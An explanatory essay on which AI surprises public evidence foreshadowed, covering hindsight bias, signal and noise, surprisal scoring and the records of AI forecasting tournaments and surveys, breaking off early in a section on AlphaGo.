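# AI surprises in hindsight: which ones public evidence foreshadowed, and why it was discounted

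## What counts as a surprise, and how can we tell whether it was foreseeable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has surprised specialists as well as the public. Over the past decade, companies, professional forecasters, financial markets and governments have all had to revise their beliefs about what AI systems could do, or how the systems and their makers would behave. An AI surprise is an outcome that a named group had given a low probability or had visibly not prepared for. Some of these outcomes came years earlier than the group expected, while others came late or have yet to happen.

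Finding an earlier warning does not establish that a careful outsider could have seen a given surprise coming. People publish so many conflicting predictions about AI that, after almost any shock, somebody can point to a text that described it. For example, the online essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* expressed regret that nobody, so far as its author knew, had foreseen companies connecting early general-purpose AI to the internet for profit instead of keeping it confined. A commenter answered that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had written in 2015 about the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems, and that Sotala had done so again in a 2018 book chapter. Another participant had bought the book and read a good part of it without ever seeing the chapter, which was number 22. The warning existed, but it does not follow that a reasonable person in 2018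 would have come across it, or should have believed it over competing predictions.

### Whose surprise, and when

An event is surprising only relative to what some group believed at some date. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, define surprise as the degree to which a person, group or organisational unit recognises that events contradict its earlier assumptions and expectations. They grade it on three dimensions: how far the event was from prior beliefs, how many of its features were unexpected, and how widely the surprise spread among the relevant people. On the first dimension, officials may never have considered the threat, may have thought it very unlikely, or may have thought it possible but improbable. An AI model can surprise investors much more than it surprises engineers who had read its maker's earlier papers.

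Scholars disagree about whether a failure to prepare counts as surprise. *Strategic Surprise*, an article from the Israeli security institute INSS, gives Ariel Levite's definition, which includes failures to predict and failures to prepare. The economist Thomas Schelling took an even wider view, in a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He included plain procrastination by governments and contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". Ikani and colleagues would exclude preparation from the definition, because a government can be completely surprised and still cope well with equipment it bought for other purposes.

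Their distinction is sound but hard to apply to AI. Few organisations write down probabilities for AI events, and their later recollections are poor evidence. Ikani and colleagues warn that analysts may understate their surprise, because it implies professional failure, while decision-makers may exaggerate theirs to excuse having done nothing. A group's action or inaction before the event is often the only evidence of what it expected. This is weaker evidence than a written forecast, because a group may expect an event and still fail to act.

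Whether a surprise was foreseeable depends as much on the date as on the group. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* considers when outsiders could have foreseen a "ChatGPT moment", the point at which people who had ignored AI saw for themselves where it was heading. It suggests that foreseeing this before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 would have been a lot to ask, but that it became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, somewhere between GPT-2 and the larger GPT-3 of 2020.

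AI surprises come in four kinds, and the evidence for each tends to sit in a different place.

- **A capability arrives sooner than expected.** Published test results are the usual evidence.
- **A capability arrives later than expected, or not at all.** The evidence is much the same, but people remember these cases less well, because nothing happens on the day. They are also the check on anyone who always predicts speed: such a person will look prescient in every case of the first kind.
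- **An incident occurs.** An AI system, or the company behind it, does something harmful or unauthorised. The company often holds the best evidence.
- **A rival advances.** What surprises people is who did it and how cheaply, more than the capability itself.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone looking back at such cases must allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows how it turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), using short accounts of events unfamiliar to the participants: a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Each account was about 150 words long and came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes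 as what had really happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the account.

In all 24 comparisons across six versions of Fischhoff's experiment, participants who read an ending gave it a higher average probability than those who read none. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was 23.4 points, in a version where participants without an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. Participants who believed the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending.

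The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, participants who weren't told an ending rated this detail 4.28, while those told that the British won rated it 5.78. Something similar happens when someone rereads an old AI paper after a breakthrough and one of its graphs now seems to have been the important one.

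Fischhoff considered the objection that people might legitimately be learning from the outcome, since hearing that the Gurkas won gives a reader some reason to think better of them. In a second experiment, he therefore told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points, close to the original figure. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the rise was 8.7 points. People could not set aside what they knew, even when predicting the answers of others who didn't know it. This second failure is more damaging for anyone judging whether a company or a ministry "should have known". Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose once people heard of it. Because surprises are by definition outcomes that seemed unlikely, hindsight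 distorts judgments about them most.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Fischhoff's groups had about 20 people each, and FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that the original has low replicability. So we can't work out how foreseeable an event was by subtracting eleven points from how obvious it seems now. Knowing about the bias doesn't help much either. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research body, describes experiments in which people could not compensate for such biases even after psychologists had briefed them and urged them to do so. Relying on what people wrote before the event is a better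 protection.

### Signals and noise

In *Hindsight bias*, a later note on this research, Fischhoff credits as a strong influence Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which studies how the United States failed to anticipate the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them.

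According to Wohlstetter, quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, the United States had never before had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy". Its codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and its analysts correctly listed British and Dutch territories as likely targets, but none of the last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter blamed "a plethora of irrelevant" material. Reports from the war in Europe competed for the same readers, and analysts focused most on whatever fitted their expectations. No person or agency held all the signals at once. The few officials who saw the decoded messages saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way.

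Washington had also gone on alert for false alarms on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October of that year. An officer who discounted a fourth warning in December was drawing on that experience, so the existence of the warning does not by itself show that he was at fault. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

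The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought her too gloomy and argued that post-war reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. Better organisation can bring scattered signals together, but it does less to reduce the noise. Public information on AI is very noisy, with product announcements, sceptical essays, leaked rumours and real advances appearing side by side every week.

### What outsiders can observe

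Some of that information is more useful because it comes with a number and a date. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Benchmarks make progress visible, but a high score may overstate what a system can do in practice, for instance if the test questions were in its training data. A *time horizon* measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

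Measurements like these allow *trend extrapolation*, which means forecasting that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a time horizon grows from one hour to two in six months. Adding an hour every six months gives a forecast of five hours two years after the starting point, while doubling every six months gives sixteen. Extrapolation also fails when a trend breaks. Ikani and colleagues note that most future events continue present trends, but those with the most impact often do not.

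Forecasts come from AI researchers, investors and *superforecasters*, among others. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. Their record is evidence that they handle probabilities well, but we need to test whether their accuracy carries over to a technical field that changes quickly.

### A test in four parts

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask of any surprise.

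1. Was the evidence public, and dated before the event?
2. Did anyone make a recorded forecast from it?
3. How often did similar evidence precede nothing?
4. Would acting on it have been worth the cost of false alarms?

The evidence must be public and dated. Papers, benchmark scores, released models and users' reports qualify, but memories, documents revised afterwards and anything only employees could read do not. Sotala's chapter qualifies because it was in print in 2018, although its obscurity helps explain why so few people used it.

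A recorded forecast shows that somebody could reach the conclusion before the outcome was known. Friedman and Zeckhauser, two scholars of foreign-policy decisions, propose a standard called "relative foresight", which compares how well decision-makers anticipated the consequences of their choices with alternative views based on similar information. This avoids having to guess what an ideally rational person would have thought. The standard is weaker for AI, because so many people make predictions about it that someone will have predicted almost any outcome. A correct forecast therefore counts for more when the forecaster gave reasons that turned out to be right, attached a probability and a date, and has been right on other questions. The lack of any forecast is weaker evidence that an outcome was unforeseeable, because perhaps nobody asked about it.

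Retrospectives most often skip the question of whether similar evidence also appeared when no surprise followed. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15*, a scholarly discussion of intelligence successes and failures, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and colleagues (2018) recall the old rule in political science against choosing cases by their outcome. A historian who studies only disasters will find warnings before every one and may conclude that warnings are reliable. If the same sort of warning also appeared before nine out of ten quiet years, it carried little information. Repeated false alarms also make whoever raises them less credible. Ikani and colleagues recount that in 2008 Western governments hesitated to accept Georgia's account of Russian intentions partly because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms.

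Even a weak signal may justify action if the stakes are high enough. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat warning as a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and they apply their model to Pearl Harbor. They find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. The probability of each possible attack remained fairly low, but the consequences were so severe that the updated estimates could still have been valuable to commanders. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the event times L exceeds C. At a probability of 5%, the loss has to be more than twenty times the cost. Asking two analysts to follow a foreign laboratory's papers easily meets that condition, but suspending a profitable product may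 not.

The answers about public evidence, recorded forecasts and false alarms together yield a grade:

- **Foreshadowed**: a careful outsider could have rated the outcome likely, in kind and rough timing, from public signals alone.
- **Partly foreshadowed**: the kind of outcome was visible in advance, but its timing or size was not.
- **Known only inside**: decisive warnings existed, but an organisation kept them to itself.
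- **Not foreshadowed**: neither outsiders nor insiders had evidence that would have made the outcome likely.

A group may reasonably decline to act on a real signal when the precaution is burdensome. That affects how much blame it deserves, but not the event's grade. Before Pearl Harbor, for example, American newspapers had covered the worsening relations with Japan well, so a war in the Pacific was foreshadowed, but the attack on Hawaii was at most partly foreshadowed. Although the best evidence was secret, "known only inside" would be the wrong label for the attack, because the people who held that evidence did not expect it either.

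### Scoring a forecast

Where a forecaster has given a probability, one can measure the size of the surprise. *Surprisal* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened, and its unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

A forecaster who gave 100% to what happened incurs zero bits of surprise, one who gave 50% incurs one bit, and each further halving adds another. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year, and another gives 20%. If the system passes, the first incurs 4.3 bits and the second 2.3. Both thought a pass unlikely, but the second was much less wrong. If the system fails, the first incurs 0.07 bits and the second 0.32, because they had given failure 95% and 80%. Over many such questions, the 20% forecaster incurs fewer bits in total only if the systems pass more than about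 one time in nine.

A single miss, however large, does not show that a forecast was bad. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. If a forecaster makes twenty independent forecasts like this, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the events will happen, and critics will remember that one. An analyst can also be wrong after sound work or right by luck, and Ikani and colleagues caution against judging the quality of an analysis by whether its result was accurate.

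Repeated misses are stronger evidence of a flawed method than a single miss. If five of those twenty events happened, the forecaster would have to explain why, because good 5% forecasts would produce that many in only about one in 400 such sets. The direction of the misses also matters. A median forecast is one that its author thinks equally likely to prove too high or too low. If eight independent medians in a row turn out too low, a method that tends to underestimate is a better explanation than one-in-256 luck.

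That argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. One improvement in how companies train their models can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks within months, and a forecaster who didn't anticipate the improvement will get all twelve wrong. Together, those errors are only slightly stronger evidence of bias than a single error. Errors become strong evidence of bias when they recur over several years, on different kinds of question, after the forecasters have seen their earlier errors and had the chance to correct them.

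## How far off have recorded forecasts been, and whose came closest?

People have predicted the future of AI since the 1950s, but forecasts specific enough to score, with dates or probabilities attached, became common only after about 2016. Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Their record on money, public opinion and other effects outside tests is more mixed.

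### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in relevant fields. The tournament had 172 questions on topics including AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

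Four of those 38 were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. The probabilities below, which each group gave to what happened, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Surprisal is in brackets.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
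| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The superforecasters' surprise at the olympiad result was 5.4 bits, which is between that of getting five and six heads in a row from a fair coin. Over all four outcomes, their surprise totaled 15 bits and the experts' totaled 9. If the outcomes were independent, the six-bit gap would mean that the experts had given the whole set about 64 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the table is closer to a record of one large error than of four separate ones.

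The forecasters were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon removal, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their underestimates of AI progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

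Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The questions somewhat favored the rules, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison does not show that trend extrapolation would have predicted an olympiad gold.

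The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term catastrophe. Forecasters who worried about AI were about as accurate as those who did not.

### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand a year later, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The group therefore seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

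| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
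| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy risk rating to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating to high | Medium | 40% likely | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
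| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where a row has two starting scores, the second is o3's, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while people were still answering the survey. This makes the near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath somewhat less impressive. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement, so most of them knew that the best score had already jumped from 2% to 24%.

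Cybench was the clearest miss among the benchmarks. Epoch AI inferred two causes from the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some had described the tasks as hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because they would bring more scrutiny.

Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, though Epoch AI considers the reasons behind them broadly right. Those reasons were that many companies tune their models for this test, that its tasks suit reasoning models, and that benchmark scores often rise quickly through the middle range before levelling off near the top. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped near 81%, since at least one of the models it had run could solve each of 87% of the problems.

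The largest error was on revenue. The median respondent expected annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's baseline, but it grew 6.5-fold. Epoch AI considered whether respondents might have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but the baseline was itself annualised, so multiplying it by a growth rate would have given the right kind of number. Epoch AI also considered the effect of an out-of-date baseline. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a better figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. However, many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold even from the corrected baseline. This faster growth accounts for most of the error.

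By contrast, respondents overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top national problem to rise four- or fivefold, but it rose by about half. Some respondents with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to increase concern. The median respondent predicted OpenAI's own risk ratings reasonably well. The worst of these forecasts gave a 30% chance to a higher rating for weapons risks, which did occur (a surprisal of 1.7 bits). The forecast was low mainly because respondents doubted that AI could give much practical help to people without expertise.

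### Earlier scoreboards

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much better than forecasters had a few years earlier. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. They also somewhat underestimated progress on a video benchmark and somewhat overestimated how well image classifiers would resist inputs designed to fool them.

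The MATH forecasters were partly unlucky, because researchers released the 50.3% result on the day the question resolved. A day's delay would have made the forecast look far better. But they had predicted a score just above 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high at the time, and AI reached it three years early. A lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the error either. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

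A commenter on Steinhardt's results suggested that the forecasters could have used public evidence of how scores on other benchmarks had moved soon after researchers introduced them. The best score on LAMBADA, for example, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought such cases justified a much wider forecast range for MATH, but admitted to reasoning after the fact.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, well within the range he expected. Metaculus, an open forecasting site that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for a second time. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that simply combining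 the methods of two published models would give 74.2%.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. In their first round of answers, they gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They had not taken into account Minerva, the Google model behind the 50.3% result, which came out just before or while they were answering. Steinhardt notes that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. If so, some of their advantage came from following the field's latest papers, which anyone could read, rather than from better judgement.

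Metaculus did less well on a broader set of questions commissioned in 2019 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because the crowd's underestimates of benchmark scores offset its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of the measures of computing power and research output are informative about AI. Some of the questions about computing power, for example, concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

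The Metaculus crowd's forecast beat a guess that treated every answer in the permitted range as equally likely on about 70% of the questions, but its average score was far below the site's average for questions of the same type. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value falling below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

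Surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 published machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with what had happened by early 2023. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median researcher expected, and six were late. The researchers' date for the history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. Alexander initially called their accuracy "mind-blowing", before he looked at a second survey.

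Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part before. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came late. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended, reached five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. Their median date for beating leading poker players was 2027, although a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019.

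Alexander suspects that many respondents gave stock answers in both 2016 and 2022: about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, about half the shift expected if everyone had given the same number of years as before. The answers also depended on the wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that outperform human workers at every task was 2061, but when Grace asked about the automation of every occupation, it was 2138. A change in wording would not have moved the median by 77 years if respondents had worked-out views of the subject.

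### Whose forecasts came closest

The forecasts that people most often cite as prescient are longer works that try to describe several years. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of how AI might develop up to that year. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader who missed the publication date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He "chickened out", as he put it in *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*, and stopped at 2026.

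Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. A story is also harder to score than a probability, because a generous reader can match its vaguer sentences to events and ignore the rest. Even so, Kokotajlo wrote his story in the same year that paid forecasters expected AI to solve about an eighth of the MATH problems by the following summer.

The forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report did not hold up, although most of its reasoning did. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI-level system, using a weighted average of five guesses drawn from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast "effective" computation was growing, meaning the amount companies could buy multiplied by how efficiently their methods used it. Her forecast was the date when effective computation would reach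 the amount needed, and it centred on the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to one number. She came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, and later data from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%. Together with some smaller underestimates, this led her to forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the rate she forecast, but less than 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

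Cotra's low figure rested mostly on a single study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for general AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out in a critique, though mainly to support a different argument. Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, later guessed correctly that methods would improve faster than she assumed. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. Under the model,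 dates as early as today's typical forecast had less than a 10% chance.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and included enough numerical predictions to grade. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted speed and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Weighting all fifteen numerical predictions equally gives a higher mean, 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. Later in 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

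AI 2027 predicted $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now put the lead at two months at most. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, largely because its estimate of the effect in early 2025 was already too high. Its authors graded these predictions themselves, but they published the full list of numerical predictions and results so others can check the grades.

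### Skill or luck?

In a large enough group of forecasters, some will look skilled by chance alone. If 421 people guessed at random whether each of eight independent quantities would come out above or below some value, there would be an 81% chance that at least one person got all eight right. The 2025 survey had only eleven questions, and the answers to several were correlated, so a high rank in one year is weak evidence of skill.

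Members of the AI Futures Project did well in that survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These three were not picked in advance, so their result is less striking than the odds of about one in a thousand that three random ranks would all fall in the top tenth. The list includes only staff who agreed to be named, and a colleague of theirs had chosen the scoring method and ruled on the answers. Their ranks are also little evidence about whether AGI is near, because respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

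Repeated success is a better test of a forecaster or a method. AI researchers did well in the 2016 survey but not in the second one. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores two years running, the second time after seeing their first error, which suggests a flaw in their method rather than bad luck.

Kokotajlo's record holds up better. He has had three partly separate tests (the 2021 essay, the 2025 survey and the first year of *AI 2027*) and did at least fairly well in each. In *AI 2027*, he was right about the direction of events but too early on the dates. It is hard to calculate how much of this is luck, because nobody has counted how many people wrote similar scenarios in 2021 and got them wrong. His group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would choose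 to keep over their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and far too low on revenue. For 2026 she instead underestimated AI's capabilities. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the same blog, reports that by mid-August AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. One of the 20% items was a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and she judged that AI had met it in spirit. The researchers Grace surveyed for AI Impacts had expected theorems of that standard in 2066 when she asked in 2016, and in 2037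 when she asked in 2022.

Steinhardt's success in 2023 rests on only two questions, as he pointed out, but he had also published his reasons. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement, estimated what each might add, and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The gain was about 18 points. He had forgotten that companies also train larger models on more data, but most of the improvements on his list occurred, so his reasoning was mostly right, which is better evidence of skill than two good forecasts alone.

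Long-range forecasts can rarely be checked this way. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded the main predictions of a well-known 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027, and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to judge. Nobody can build a track record on the arrival of AGI itself, since it happens at most once, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

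### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, even after several rounds of feedback. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. So did Todd's own projections from March 2025, which critics had dismissed as hype. Company leaders were the main exception, as developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

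The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), over nine months superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Even so, within weeks a new model had nearly reached the time horizon that both groups expected for the end of 2026.

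Overestimates are more common among bold claims by famous people. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are more likely than others to be extreme.

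Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty (Muehlhauser 2016). But Muehlhauser's study of past AI forecasts found that later writers had exaggerated the optimism of the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Most experts had become cautious by the mid-1970s. People who later discounted forecasts of fast progress because "AI always overpromises" were relying on a record that came largely from a few well-known individuals.

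Outside the benchmarks, forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, the growth of supercomputers and the number of research papers. Epoch AI suggests that respondents to the 2025 survey did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI system a clear measure of success and quick feedback, whereas a real research team works on many things at once in millions of lines of code. So a forecaster can predict the RE-Bench score almost exactly, as the median respondent did, and still not know how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

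AI revenue grew faster than even the most enthusiastic group expected, so usefulness does not always lag behind test scores. Customers were paying for AI that did some tasks very well long before it could do all the parts of an ordinary project. When Cotra checked in August 2026, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's mathematics olympiad, but she knew of none that had organised a wedding for a hundred guests.

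## Did published research give notice of AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT?

Few people published dated forecasts about AI before 2016, so the best evidence of what people expected before the early surprises comes from research papers and interviews. Three of those surprises are well documented: the victory of the Go program AlphaGo over a top player in March 2016, the abilities of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and the public's reception of ChatGPT after November 2022.

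### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In 2014 the strongest Go programs still played like good amateurs. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described the two usual explanations for this. A Go player has 361 possible opening moves and hundreds of options for most of the game, compared with around fifty in chess. Positions are also harder to judge, because counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead in chess, but nobody had found a good equivalent for Go. The best programs judged positions using Monte Carlo tree search. They played each candidate position out to the end many times, using random or very simple moves, and favoured the positions that led to the most wins.

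The public record before the match was as follows:

- March 2014: Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda, but with a four-stone head start.
- May 2014: Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired that programs might need another ten years to win without a head start, though he disliked making predictions.
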